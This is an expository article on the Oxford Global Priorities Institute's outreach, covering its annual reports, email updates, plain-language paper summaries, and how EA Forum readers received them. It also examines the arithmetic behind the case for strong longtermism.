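# The Global Priorities Institute's newsletter, paper summaries and public outreach

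## What the institute was and whom it wanted to reach

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied how to do the most good with limited resources. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers and economists, later joined by psychologists, wrote mainly for other academics. They also told a wider public about their work through email updates, annual reports, talks, forum posts and short plain-language summaries of their papers.

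GPI did what it called global priorities research, which is academic research on how to use limited resources to do the most good. One question in the field is how saving a life from malaria today compares with averting a pandemic centuries from now. The institute grew out of effective altruism (EA), a social movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Michelle Hutchinson, who helped set up GPI, hoped it would be the start of the movement's "academic wing".

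The Global Priorities Institute sat within the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and worked with the Department of Economics. In *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018), the university thanked three donors: Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about £2.4 million over five years to pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. Private donors had given about £3 million by the end of 2019. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended another £2.1 million for operational costs.

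The founding director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher who had moved from the philosophy of physics to ethics. Her successor was Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, posted in April 2023, Vivalt wanted GPI to move into psychology and do more empirical economics, since its economists had until then worked largely on theory. When Vivalt later resigned, the philosopher Adam Bales was to serve as acting director.

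In September 2019 GPI began posting working papers on its website. A working paper is a draft research article, usually made public before a journal has accepted it. The series started with 13 papers by GPI's own researchers and later included work by outside scholars. It lasted longer than most of the institute's other activities, and *History of GPI*, the institute's final home page, still lists the papers. That page gives the date of the institute's closure but not the reason.

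### What GPI meant by "outreach"

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) used "outreach" more narrowly than most universities, where it means talking to the public. Greaves's section headed "Academic outreach" in the 2018-19 annual report, which GPI posted online in December 2019, describes how the institute found researchers at other universities with related interests and drew them into the field. GPI wanted more global priorities research to exist and did not expect to produce all of it itself.

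To that end, GPI ran two-day workshops where its own researchers and outsiders presented unfinished work, sometimes in three-minute outlines. Each summer, an early-career programme brought younger researchers to Oxford for up to about eight weeks. Each worked closely with a GPI researcher on a new project, often unrelated to their earlier work, and presented it at a closing conference. GPI also hosted senior academics as visitors. This kind of outreach would succeed if the people it reached went home and wrote papers of their own.

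"Outreach" still had the same meaning in January 2022, when the Global Priorities Institute published its plan for the year on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main online discussion site. The plan again listed workshops, visitors and distinguished lectures under "Academic outreach". A separate heading, "Engagement with EA community", covered the movement's donors, organisations and members. The plan had no heading for policymakers or the general public.

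The institute had three audiences, and reaching one did little to reach the others. An economist at another university might read a working paper for its model and want to extend it. A donor or a charity's research staff would want to know whether the paper's conclusion should change where money goes. A civil servant would probably need that conclusion tied to a decision already under consideration, and would be unlikely to come across a philosophy working paper.

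In November 2018 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) advertised for a Head of Research Operations, whose duties included promoting the field to academics and presenting GPI's work to the public. The same person was to help set strategy, organise events, raise money, manage the finances and recruit an operations team. GPI's research agendas, which listed the questions it thought worth studying, were also written for academics. *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2017) was intended primarily for academics who might work at or with GPI.

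### Why academics came first

Hutchinson explained the thinking behind GPI a few weeks before it opened, in an interview for episode *#16* of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017). She said that EA and universities had stayed surprisingly separate, even though several of the movement's founders were academics. These founders had tended to do their EA work in their spare time. As a result, she said, the movement was missing both good research and talented people.

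Hutchinson also saw a danger in staying outside academia. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both attracted press attention in the 1970s but then grew little. She thought this was partly because their supporters had dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields and had won publicity before much of the scientific work existed. The scientists tried to shut them out. EA, with its quick answers and growing resources, could likewise irritate people who had spent decades on similar problems.

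Her hopeful precedent was neoliberalism, a school of economic thought that had a poor reputation in the 1940s and 1950s but was dominant by the 1970s. Its supporters had developed their ideas inside universities, where critics could test them from all sides. Academics also advise policymakers, talk to the media and teach a country's future leaders.

Two failures and one success are little evidence for a strategy, and Hutchinson was cautious about them. She allowed that cryonics and nanotechnology might have stalled for many reasons, and described the history of neoliberalism as her impression. A year later, Greaves made a case based on something easier to check. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *#46* of the same podcast, she pointed out that lecturers build their courses from whatever decent academic literature exists, and that there was none on many questions that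 mattered to EA. Students came across the ideas on websites, in student societies or in the pub, and many rejected them. Greaves believed the ideas were good and that a more rigorous treatment would win more people over.

Hiring was another reason for this. Some strong researchers would work for GPI only because an Oxford post kept their academic careers open. Hutchinson said that people who leave academia find it very hard to get a top professorship later.

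A university institute needed an endowment of around £5 million to hire one person indefinitely. Large grant applications took about a year to produce money and did not always succeed. Papers on GPI's topics were also hard to publish in leading journals, so GPI planned for researchers to spend half their time on the common agenda and half on whatever they liked, including work that would protect their careers, even if it was unrelated to global priorities.

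The main drawback for readers outside universities was delay. Hutchinson acknowledged that much EA research has to be quick, because people are deciding where to give now. Some of GPI's donors thought less academic organisations would produce usable answers sooner, but supported GPI because they wanted academia to engage with the questions. When Wiblin asked Greaves in 2018 whether GPI's research had changed her mind on other practical matters, she asked him to come back in a year or two.

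People at first called the planned institute the Institute for Effective Altruism. Hutchinson gave several reasons for changing the name, including that the old one sounded as if it concerned only individuals, while GPI also wanted to study what governments should do, and that researchers would have fewer associations with a new name. Greaves told Wiblin that GPI avoided the term "effective altruism" with academics, and that she was using it so much on the podcast only because of its audience.

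The papers themselves were not adapted to their audience in this way. The annual report that GPI posted on the EA Forum in December 2019 ended with a selection of abstracts from the papers. One concerned strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. The abstract defined this as the claim that, in many decisions, the option that is "ex ante best" is among "a fairly small subset of options", namely those with the best expected effects on the very long run. "Ex ante" means judged on what one knows at the time. Philosophers need that precision to attack or defend the claim, but a donor might give up before finishing the sentence.

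### The route from paper to effect

GPI's first audience was academics, but it said in its November 2018 update that it wanted to found an academic field "in order to enable policymakers and intergovernmental bodies" to make decisions based on what would improve the world most. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) said their core belief was that people will not widely set priorities by effectiveness until there is a broad base of good research on how to do it.

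Greaves described two ways in which academics have influence. Governments consult experts directly when they are considering a policy. Academics also teach the people who will later hold power, a slower route that she called "influencing the influencers". She thought direct influence was stronger in economics than in philosophy, but GPI, which philosophers had founded, was weaker in economics during its first years. In late 2018 it had about four full-time philosophers and a smaller, part-time group of economists. Its first two full-time postdoctoral economists arrived only in autumn 2020.

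GPI's criteria for choosing papers also left out policymakers. Its researchers met in working groups, listed possible articles and ranked them by likely impact. In the November 2018 update, GPI explained that impact meant engaging other academics and providing value to the EA community. Policymakers would benefit eventually, through the field that the papers helped to build.

The institute could have influence much sooner through the EA community. Greaves and colleagues observed that few people or institutions regularly ask which option would do the most good, considered impartially, and that the EA community was the significant exception. Open Philanthropy alone had made roughly 1,000 grants since 2012, worth more than $1.1 billion. A paper that changed the minds of a few grant-makers could redirect money years before a generation of students gained any influence.

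In 2017 Wiblin had told Hutchinson that people often suspect nobody reads an academic paper except its author, two reviewers and perhaps the author's parents. Hutchinson agreed that this was a risk. For questions EA needed answered, she said, GPI could rely on personal contact. It shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and could ask an Open Philanthropy employee on its board what research would be useful and in what form. For papers meant to influence academics, GPI would probably count the response papers that other scholars wrote. If few appeared, it would have to rethink its strategy.

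Four years later, contact of that kind no longer seemed enough. In its January 2022 plan, GPI warned that its research could become too "ivory-tower", meaning shaped by the concerns of mainstream academia at the expense of people practising effective altruism (EA). The strategy itself created this risk, because researchers who need to publish in journals will drift towards the problems that journals tend to publish on. GPI proposed more direct contact between its individual researchers and the people making practical decisions in EA, so that those decisions could guide the research.

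GPI also planned more outreach to the effective altruism (EA) community. It wrote that several of its "key routes to impact" depended on the uptake of its ideas in that community, which was also an important source of recruits. It promised talks at EA events, podcast appearances and a web resource with summaries of its most important papers.

Not all of GPI's staff ranked these routes the same way. In 2020 one of them, commenting in a personal capacity, listed four possible theories of change (accounts of how an organisation's work leads to the results it wants). GPI could build academic credibility for long-run influence, produce research that donors and policymakers could act on, try to influence policymakers and the public directly, or teach the next generation. By then it had mostly laid foundations for academic credibility, and the commenter doubted that it could pursue all four well.

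A reader raised the question again in response to the January 2022 plan, having noticed the ambitious targets for numbers of papers and GPI's admission that its project to design better measures of progress was on hold. The reader asked what GPI wanted people to do with the research, and whether it was meant to spread gradually through EA and academia or had a more direct goal in policy or philanthropy.

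Philip Trammell, an economist at GPI who was still a doctoral student, said his main goal was to produce research that philanthropists find useful. His second was to persuade other academics to see certain questions in a more "EA" way and to change their teaching and research accordingly. He said that changing policy was not a focus, and that his colleagues probably had somewhat different aims. His order reverses the institute's usual one, which put academics ahead of donors, and it leaves out the policymakers the institute had included in 2018.

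The reader was delighted by the examples and wanted GPI to publicise them more. Trammell was warier, because judging research by its visible and immediate results could mislead, especially in philosophy, which is further "upstream" from action. Trammell wrote that most philosophers have basically no impact, while a few, such as Locke, Marx and Singer, have had an enormous and mostly very indirect one. Another commenter suggested the first ten minutes of a 2018 conference talk as a good overview of GPI's theory of change, though it was by then "a bit outdated".

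## The email newsletter and the annual reports

GPI kept its followers informed mainly through email updates, sent to anyone who signed up, and reports on its activities, posted every year or two. The reports are still online, but almost nothing remains of the emails.

### The email updates

The *Contact us* page on the Global Priorities Institute's website had an invitation to join the mailing list at the bottom, below the postal address and a link to a form for people who wanted to work with GPI or attend its events. The address was Trajan House, an Oxford building that GPI finished moving into in 2021, so this version of the page probably dates from after the move.

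GPI's mailing list seems to be older. In October 2019, *List of EA-related email newsletters* (Gertler, 2019) collected newsletters that might interest readers of the EA movement's own newsletter, but did not include GPI. The next day, David Nash put GPI first in a comment listing more than 60 organisations and publications whose updates he subscribed to.

No issue of GPI's newsletter seems to survive in a public archive, so its contents, tone, frequency and number of readers are unknown.

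In a post on 24 December 2019, GPI told EA Forum readers how to follow its research. It directed them to its website for the working papers, the research agenda and recordings of talks, but did not mention the emails. The post also listed an early-career summer programme, with applications closing on 10 January, and a workshop and junior research positions in economics, with applications closing later that month. Anyone who first heard of the summer programme from this post had 17 days to apply, over Christmas. GPI's previous general update had come 13 months earlier, so a regular email would have been useful to these readers.

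GPI also sent news to a monthly round-up on the EA Forum, for which organisations wrote their own entries and editors tidied the wording. These entries show what GPI chose to tell outside readers. In its four-sentence entry for May 2023, GPI announced that Vivalt had become director, linked to her plans and thanked Greaves, whose term had ended in 2022. The entry had no research news. A separate notice in the same round-up listed GPI's two memorial lectures that June, which were free and open to the public.

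GPI had no entry in the July 2023 round-up, although the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page, which lists posts by and about GPI, has two new papers and a paper summary from 4 July alone. GPI seems to have used the round-up for occasional announcements and posted its research separately.

In the May round-up, another research organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, linked to a web copy of its quarterly research update for people who were not on its mailing list. If GPI had done the same with its emails, it would have reached more people with almost no extra effort, and some issues would probably still be available.

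### The annual reports

The Global Priorities Institute's first general update, in November 2018, combined a progress report with a job advertisement. GPI described seven topics its working groups had studied, mostly as questions a donor could understand. One was how donors should act when others are also deciding what to fund. Another was whether an action's indirect effects might matter more than its direct effects, which are usually all that charity evaluators count.

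The update ended with abstracts of ten papers in progress, most of them much harder to read than the questions. An exception was a study by the economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan of hand-powered water pumps in rural Tanzania, where more than 500 organisations had installed pumps with little coordination. He estimated that using the same pump technology everywhere would raise the share of working pumps by 6 percentage points, and charging for water everywhere would raise it by 11. A development charity could use those estimates, but few of the other abstracts had a result that anyone outside a university could act on.

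The first formal annual report, *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2018-19*, came a year later. In it, Greaves wrote that most of GPI's first 13 working papers were about longtermism, and acknowledged that the papers reflected a team of philosophers. GPI put five recorded talks on its website in August 2019. By December the site had six, along with that year's two memorial lectures.

Greaves attached five abstracts. Christian Tarsney's, which is easy to follow, examines the objection that the far future is so hard to predict that short-term effects should still settle most decisions. Andreas Mogensen's needs more background. Greaves and MacAskill had argued that far-future effects determine which option is best and, because so much is at stake, what we ought to do. Mogensen rejected the second step. In his abstract, he calls the two claims "axiological" and "deontic" longtermism but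 does not explain the "stakes-sensitivity argument" meant to connect them. A reader without training in philosophy could easily miss that GPI was publicising a criticism of its own director's paper.

The next report on the forum, from January 2022, covered late 2020 to late 2021. It was longer and included more figures about the Global Priorities Institute's work with outside academics.

| | 2018-19 | 2020-21 |
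|---|---|---|
| New working papers by GPI researchers | 13 | 7 |
| Working papers by outside authors | not given | 8 |
| Workshops | 3 | 3, all online |
| Early-career researchers on the summer programme | 14, for up to about eight weeks | 26, for four weeks |
| Senior visitors | 10 | 8, all remote |
| Funding | £5.5 million since GPI began | not given |

In its report for 2020-21, GPI counted seven new papers of its own, but the appendix lists eight, and GPI did not explain the difference.

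The fall from 13 papers to seven is also hard to interpret. One of Greaves's aims in 2019 was to expand GPI's research output, and by January 2022 the institute had 15 full-time researchers, but some had only just arrived. A few of the original 13 papers were also older work that GPI put online when it launched the series. During 2020-21, GPI had also submitted seven papers to leading journals, and journals had accepted two. The report did not compare any of these figures with those of earlier years.

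Three online GPI workshops drew 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside the institute. Of these, 23 economists (more than a third) and 25 philosophers (about a fifth) presented research. The economists' share was encouraging because GPI was trying hard to build up its economics side. GPI had moved the workshops online because of the pandemic, and found that this made them easier and cheaper to attend.

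GPI was also preparing a book of essays on longtermism. The institute had commitments for 33 chapters, 29 of them from outside authors, and Oxford University Press had accepted the proposal. The book, *Essays on Longtermism*, came out in 2025, the year GPI closed.

In the earlier report, Greaves gave totals for grants and private donations but did not say how GPI had spent the money. The 2022 report had no funding figures. Open Philanthropy's own list of grants gives $3.3 million for 2021, $2.3 million for 2022 and two grants in 2023 of $2.5 million and $3.1 million, but it does not cover private donors. The smaller 2023 grant appears to be the £2.1 million that Open Philanthropy recommended that February.

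The EA Forum's page has no general report on GPI's activities after January 2022, and none for the academic year 2019-20. GPI may have published others on its own website, where it also put the 2018-19 report. The closest thing to a later report on the forum is Vivalt's April 2023 post, which was mainly about the future. Vivalt invited people who wanted to contribute to get in touch, but warned that she could not answer every email. She also asked for feedback on the research agenda, which GPI planned to update that summer.

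In November 2023 a reader asked on the forum which version of GPI's economics agenda was the latest and when GPI had updated it. GPI announced its new agendas there on 29 November 2024. It could have used an annual report in between to tell people that the work was taking longer than planned.

### How candid the reports were

In its 2022 report, GPI acknowledged that it had low demographic diversity, "with a heavy preponderance of white males", like the EA movement and the academic fields it worked in. It worried that this could become self-reinforcing if it put off talented people from other groups. GPI started with gender, setting targets for the share of women at its workshops and on its visitor programmes. The targets were somewhat above women's share in the fields it recruited from, and GPI said it had met most of them.

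However, GPI published neither the targets nor the results, so readers could not tell how ambitious the targets were or how far GPI fell short of those it missed. GPI kept working on the problem, advertising a workshop for under-represented groups in March 2022 and a student workshop that December to promote "intellectual and cultural diversity" in the field.

GPI set "ambitious targets" for how many papers would reach each stage of publication in 2022 but did not say what they were, so outsiders could not check a year later whether it had met them.

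GPI's most important admission was that it had no agreed quantitative measures of progress. It said it had a reasonably clear idea of what it wanted to have helped bring about in about fifty years, and a strategy for getting there, which included nearer goals such as publishing in prestigious journals and encouraging other academics to work on its topics. It could judge its progress towards these goals informally, but its only numbers were what it called "crude indicators", such as how many papers it had published. A count of papers does not show whether they were important, whether anyone cited them or whether a donor acted on them.

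GPI began a project in 2021 to design better measures. It stopped work on the project when its Research Manager resigned, because nobody else had time. GPI planned to resume after hiring a replacement, but the forum's list of its posts shows no sign of a result.

GPI's workshop and visitor figures measure how many people it reached, but not what they did afterwards. Some of the 179 outside participants may already have been working on GPI's topics, and others may never have returned to them. Neither annual report gives the count of response papers that Hutchinson had proposed. The best evidence of influence in the 2022 report is the eight working papers by outside authors. GPI said that several of them came fairly directly from contact with the institute, for instance during a visit.

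There is even less information about readers outside universities. GPI did not report how many people received its emails, opened them or clicked through to a paper. The shelved project might not have changed this, since both of the nearer goals GPI gave as examples concerned academics. GPI did want to know about its influence on philanthropy, but it could have measured that without learning anything about the newsletter.

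The most concrete examples of influence came from Trammell's comments under the Global Priorities Institute's post. He wrote that his work on when philanthropists should spend their money had led Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, to launch the Patient Philanthropy Fund. He added that professors at Yale and the University of Michigan were teaching courses on longtermism based largely on GPI papers. These examples would have strengthened the report, but Trammell picked them from memory to answer a question, so they do not show how often GPI's papers had any effect.

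On its last home page, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) reported 20 academic workshops over its seven years. It also listed where people from its predoctoral programme in economics went next, with 14 university placements, including Stanford, MIT and two at Chicago. This list of future academics is one of the few places where GPI reported what happened to people after they left.

### The mailing list after closure

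The same page has a new invitation to sign up for emails about "any future research endeavours" that continue the Global Priorities Institute's mission. GPI did not say who would send the emails, whether there would be any, or whether people on the old list needed to sign up again. No email to this list has become public since GPI closed.

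## The plain-language paper summaries

The Global Priorities Institute promised paper summaries in January 2022 and wanted them to be "concise and accessible". It posted the first two on the EA Forum on 29 April. Until then, GPI had usually announced a paper there with its abstract or opening text, both written for academics.

One of the two was *Paper summary: The case for strong longtermism* (Thornley, 2022). In a note at the top, GPI said it wanted to make its research more accessible to "people outside of academic philosophy", such as interested members of the EA community. The note did not mention policymakers or journalists. GPI also asked readers whether the summaries were useful.

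### The writers and the papers they covered

GPI had posted three more summaries by October 2022, according to the EA Forum's list of its posts, and it posted two more that December. The latest summary on the forum's GPI page is from May 2024.

The opening lines of a summary named its writer, who in the following cases had not written the paper itself. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at GPI, wrote *Summary: The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, on Tarsney's paper, and the summary on strong longtermism. Rhys Southan wrote *Summary: Moral demands and the far future*, *Summary: Staking our future* and *Paper summary: The paralysis argument* (2022). Riley Harris wrote *Summary: In defence of fanaticism*, *Summary: High risk, low reward* and one on whether we live at the "hinge of history", which van der Merwe and Stafforini's *Future Matters Reader* also released as a podcast episode.

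Most summaries take between three and seven minutes to read, by the forum's estimates. They introduce a question, go through the argument under headings and end with a list of references. The tone varies by writer. Southan began the summary on moral demands by defining consequentialism as the view that right actions are those that maximise good and minimise bad. Tomi Francis began *Summary: A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* with the risk of being run over on the way to the shops and a loan from a loan shark called "Killer Clive".

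The Global Priorities Institute marked 18 papers on its final home page as having a summary. Ten are about longtermism and future generations, and four are about decision theory, including how to treat tiny probabilities. Two are about risks from artificial intelligence, one is about political institutions, and one is about whether we live in a computer simulation. Mogensen or MacAskill wrote or co-wrote ten of the 18.

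GPI also chose some papers that did not support longtermism. Three of the summarised papers are by David Thorstad, a GPI philosopher who questions claims that many longtermists rely on. In the paper that Harris summarised as *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues against the view that making human extinction slightly less likely is by far the best use of our resources.

All 18 summarised papers are on the philosophy list. The same page lists more than 40 papers in economics and 19 in psychology, none marked as having a summary. GPI seems to have been thinking mainly of philosophers' jargon, judging by its note about readers outside academic philosophy, but an economic model is no easier for a donor to follow. Oddly, GPI summarised MacAskill's paper on when to donate but not Trammell's on the same question, although Trammell's work had, by his account, led a charity to set up a fund.

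### What Thornley kept and cut

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), the first paper to be summarized, is more than 30 pages long. Thornley's summary takes about four minutes to read.

Thornley explains the structure of the argument well and defines the terms that GPI's 2018-19 annual report had left undefined. The axiological claim is about the value of our actions, and the deontic claim is about what we should do. The stakes-sensitivity argument connects them. If some actions have much better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from us and violate no serious moral constraint, we should do one of them. Greaves and MacAskill think that giving money to prevent pandemics meets all three conditions.

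Thornley also explains "persistent states", which are conditions that tend to last a long time once they come about. Human extinction and human survival are both examples. Greaves and MacAskill use the idea to answer the worry that the effects of anything we do now will fade over the centuries. If we can make the world more likely to settle into a good persistent state rather than a bad one, the effect will last.

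Other parts remain difficult. Thornley lists five versions of the objection that we are clueless about the far future, including "conscious unawareness" and "ambiguity aversion", and reports that none defeats the argument. He does not explain what they are or how Greaves and MacAskill reply. The paper gives an example of conscious unawareness, which means knowing that you have not thought of some important considerations. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because it would not have occurred to them to hasten the scientific revolution. An example like this would have helped GPI's intended readers more than the list of names did.

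Thornley also leaves out discounting, which is a more serious omission. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a benefit does not matter less simply because it comes later. They call this assumption "near-essential" and accept that their argument would fail with even a modest discount rate. They say that almost all moral philosophers and a fair number of economists agree with them. A reader who rejects the assumption has no need to go through the rest of the argument.

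### The arithmetic

The argument depends on how many people will live in the future "in expectation", meaning the average across all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. Thornley uses this figure to calculate how many extra lives we could expect from spending $100 on preventing extinction.

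For pandemics, the calculation starts with $250 billion spent on stronger healthcare systems, which would cut the risk of extinction over the next hundred years by about 1 in 2,200,000. Dividing 10²⁴ by 2,200,000 gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ extra lives. That is about 180 million lives for each $100 spent, which Greaves and MacAskill round to 200 million. The best charities working on present-day problems save about one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

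Thornley also gives a much lower figure of at least 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) expected future lives, based on a 0.1% chance that humanity survives on Earth for another billion years with ten billion lives per century. He presents this as a minimum and moves on to 10²⁴ without redoing the calculation. With 10¹⁴ lives, spending on pandemics adds only about 0.018 lives per $100, less than the 0.025 that a good charity saves today.

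The gap is small, since about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ future lives would make the two options equal, and a 0.14% chance of surviving for a billion years would be enough. The estimate of pandemic risk is also very rough. Greaves and MacAskill used a risk of 1 in 22,000, but the estimates in their source ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. With only 10¹⁴ future lives, either option could therefore be better.

In the full paper, Greaves and MacAskill worry that the case for strong longtermism might depend entirely on tiny chances of futures in which humanity settles space, so they repeat each calculation with two lower population estimates. The lowest, also 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for about a million years and has no chance of a larger future. The table gives their results in extra lives, or the equivalent, per $100.

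| Expected future lives | Detecting asteroids | Preventing pandemics | Making advanced AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

They say that only AI, not asteroids or pandemics, supports their view on the restricted estimate. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, the spending would cut the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. They think both figures are cautious but admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how much AI safety work helps.

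Someone who doubts that humanity will ever leave Earth therefore has to rely on the least well-supported of the three calculations. Readers could not have learned this from the summary, because Thornley includes only the main estimates for asteroids and pandemics and gives no cost-effectiveness figure for AI. He discusses AI in response to a different objection, from people who care about making lives good but do not think it matters whether more people exist. For them, extinction might not be so bad, but an AI with the wrong values could still make future people's lives worse.

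### Fanaticism and the comments

In decision theory, fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a sure, modest good. Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. Thornley illustrates the objection with the example of spending $1 billion on AI for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which "might seem fanatical" when the money could almost certainly help many people now.

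In the paper, Greaves and MacAskill use the same 1-in-100,000 chance to make the opposite point, that society would not be fanatical to act on it. Nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, they argue, although the risk of dying on such a drive is about one in a million, a tenth as large. Their own example of a choice that seems fanatical is far more extreme: giving up a certainty of saving a thousand people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion.

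They are less confident about individuals. They estimate that a $10,000 donation might cut the risk of extinction by only one in ten billion, and accept that this may be too small a chance to act on. Thornley leaves out the distinction between societies and individuals, and two of his readers soon argued about it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had not read the paper, objected to the idea, reported by Thornley, that perhaps "we should be fanatical on balance". A true fanatic, he wrote, would look for whatever gave the best chance of infinite value, such as a way to prevent the heat death of the universe. Longtermists do not choose their projects that way, so he thought they should not use "fanaticism is fine" to persuade people.

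Jack Malde, a forum user who had long wanted GPI's research to be easier to read, replied that reducing extinction risk is probably the best way to increase the chance of infinite value, but he was less sure that this was why people did it. He thought giving to a long-term fund instead of a proven charity was already fairly fanatical, and quoted Thornley's 1-in-100,000 example as evidence.

Shah answered that he knew of nobody working to prevent a catastrophe who thought $1 billion would achieve so little. Malde was arguing that any one person's chance of making the difference is very small. Shah replied that voting and buying less chicken are also fanatical by that standard. He thought he was more likely to avert an existential catastrophe than to decide the next US presidential election with his vote. Malde accepted that voting might count as fanatical, and they mostly agreed by the end.

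Greaves and MacAskill would have agreed with Shah that $1 billion could well achieve more, since their figure of 1 in 100,000 was a lower bound. They had also conceded much of Malde's point about individuals. The summary started a good discussion, but Shah and Malde had to work out for themselves distinctions that were already in the paper.

A reader named Grayden called 10²⁴ the key assumption and warned that it could easily be wrong "by several orders of magnitude". He was right that it matters most, but spending on pandemics would do less good than the best present-day charities only if the figure were nearly ten orders of magnitude too high. An error that large is possible for someone who rules out space settlement and conscious machines, since the paper's restricted estimate is exactly ten orders of magnitude lower.

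Another reader, Michael Wiebe, asked what longtermism added to the usual EA aim of saving as many lives as possible per dollar. David Reinstein suggested the difference was that longtermism counts lives that would not otherwise exist. Thornley had compared "extra lives" with lives saved as if the two were worth the same. Greaves and MacAskill state this assumption before their calculations, but Thornley discusses it only after giving the results.

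### Shorter and more technical versions

Malde first commented under the summary that he was "super excited" for GPI to continue. He suggested that it could pay people to write more, but did not think he could write any himself as a non-academic. Six months later, posting as JKM (2022), he summarized five papers in *Mini summaries of GPI papers*, which takes about six minutes to read. Each summary opened with a "bottom line" for people who were "extra lazy / time poor", followed by a few bullet points.

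Malde thought GPI's own summaries might be too long to attract many readers. He also said they took GPI a long time to produce and were not all in one place. The institute had posted only five by then. It later gathered 15 of them, with their opening lines, on a page called *Summaries of GPI's working papers*. The surviving version of that page includes a summary from May 2024, so it dates from that month or later.

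GPI's staff welcomed the competition. Thornley called it a "nice post" and voted for more. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thanked Malde and promised to speak to Sven, the colleague who organised GPI's summaries. One reader said they wanted to read GPI's papers but had never opened one because they looked "big and academic".

The mini-summaries worked better for some papers than for others. The one for Tarsney's paper concludes that longtermism holds up well if you are willing to let very small probabilities guide you, and otherwise faces a fairly serious challenge, so a busy donor gets both the conclusion and the condition it depends on. For the paper on strong longtermism, Malde worked from Thornley's summary and reused its closing words as his bottom line. He left out every number and wrote that the argument requires only a "non-negligible" chance of surviving until Earth becomes uninhabitable, settling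 space or creating digital minds. But on Thornley's figures, a 0.1% chance of lasting that long on Earth would not be enough to justify the spending on pandemics.

Malde posted a second set in May 2024, this time with GPI's approval. He summarised four papers and copied the abstracts of two empirical ones. Another paper's author did not think a short summary would be appropriate.

In a 2024 series, *Global Priorities Institute Working Paper Summaries*, Noah Varley summarised nine papers that GPI had not yet summarised. His summaries are about as long as GPI's but more technical. The difference is clearest for Hayden Wilkinson's "In defence of fanaticism", which both Varley and Harris summarised. Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is hard to accept but that every way of avoiding it is probably worse.

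Harris begins with a choice between spending £1,500 on malaria nets and giving it to a project to simulate human brains that is very unlikely to succeed. He then asks the reader to imagine being certain to get a prize of one unit of value, and being offered a prize ten billion times larger in return for a 0.00001% risk of getting nothing. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one on similar terms. After 9,999,999 trades, they have a 0.00001% chance of an unimaginably large prize. To avoid fanaticism, the reader has to say either that one of these trades was bad or that a series of good trades can leave them worse off.

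In *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* (2024), Varley makes the same argument with symbols and named principles, and refers readers to pages of the paper for the mathematics. The summary was meant to make the argument easier to follow while weakening it as little as possible, but one commenter still found the summary "a lot to take in". Varley also includes evidence that people have poor instincts about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1-in-100 chance of error as on one with a 1-in-a-million chance.

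Harris's version is easier for a donor to use. It has a table of the problems Wilkinson finds and ends with practical implications, such as a stronger case for lobbying governments to reduce their nuclear arsenals. However, Harris garbles one example, which is meant to show that a preference should stay the same when the stakes grow. It describes someone who would save one life rather than two and therefore two million rather than one million. Varley's formal definition avoids the confusion.

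GPI posted Harris's summary in May 2024, almost four months after Varley's, according to the EA Forum's page. Later that month it posted a summary of Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis", which Varley had covered in March. Varley's series also covered two papers by authors on GPI's economics list, one on training people in altruism and one on the tragedy of the commons. GPI's final home page has no summary of either paper.

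## How the work reached forum readers and policy readers

GPI did not publish readership figures, so the best evidence of interest outside universities is karma, the net score from readers' votes on an EA Forum post. The forum's page on GPI lists more than 100 posts, most by or about the institute, with their scores, dates and comment counts.

### Abstracts and summaries

Nine papers appear on that page twice, first in a post with the abstract or opening text and later as a GPI plain-language summary. The table gives each post's karma and its date on the forum.

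| Paper | Abstract post | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| The scope of longtermism | 4 (May 2021) | 52 (December 2023) |
| When should an effective altruist donate? | 3 (August 2019) | 45 (July 2023) |
| The case for strong longtermism | 14 (September 2019) | 43 (April 2022) |
| In defence of fanaticism | 13 (January 2021) | 29 (May 2024) |
| Staking our future | 3 (August 2019) | 25 (June 2022) |
| The weight of suffering | 48 (August 2023) | 24 (May 2024) |
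| Moral demands and the far future | 3 (May 2020) | 21 (April 2022) |
| Do not go gentle | 4 (April 2021) | 21 (December 2022) |
| Simulation expectation | 12 (October 2021) | 10 (September 2023) |

The summary has more karma than the abstract for seven of the nine papers, and the median is 25 for summaries and 4 for abstracts. Much of this gap probably comes from how GPI put its early abstracts online rather than from the summaries' plainer language.

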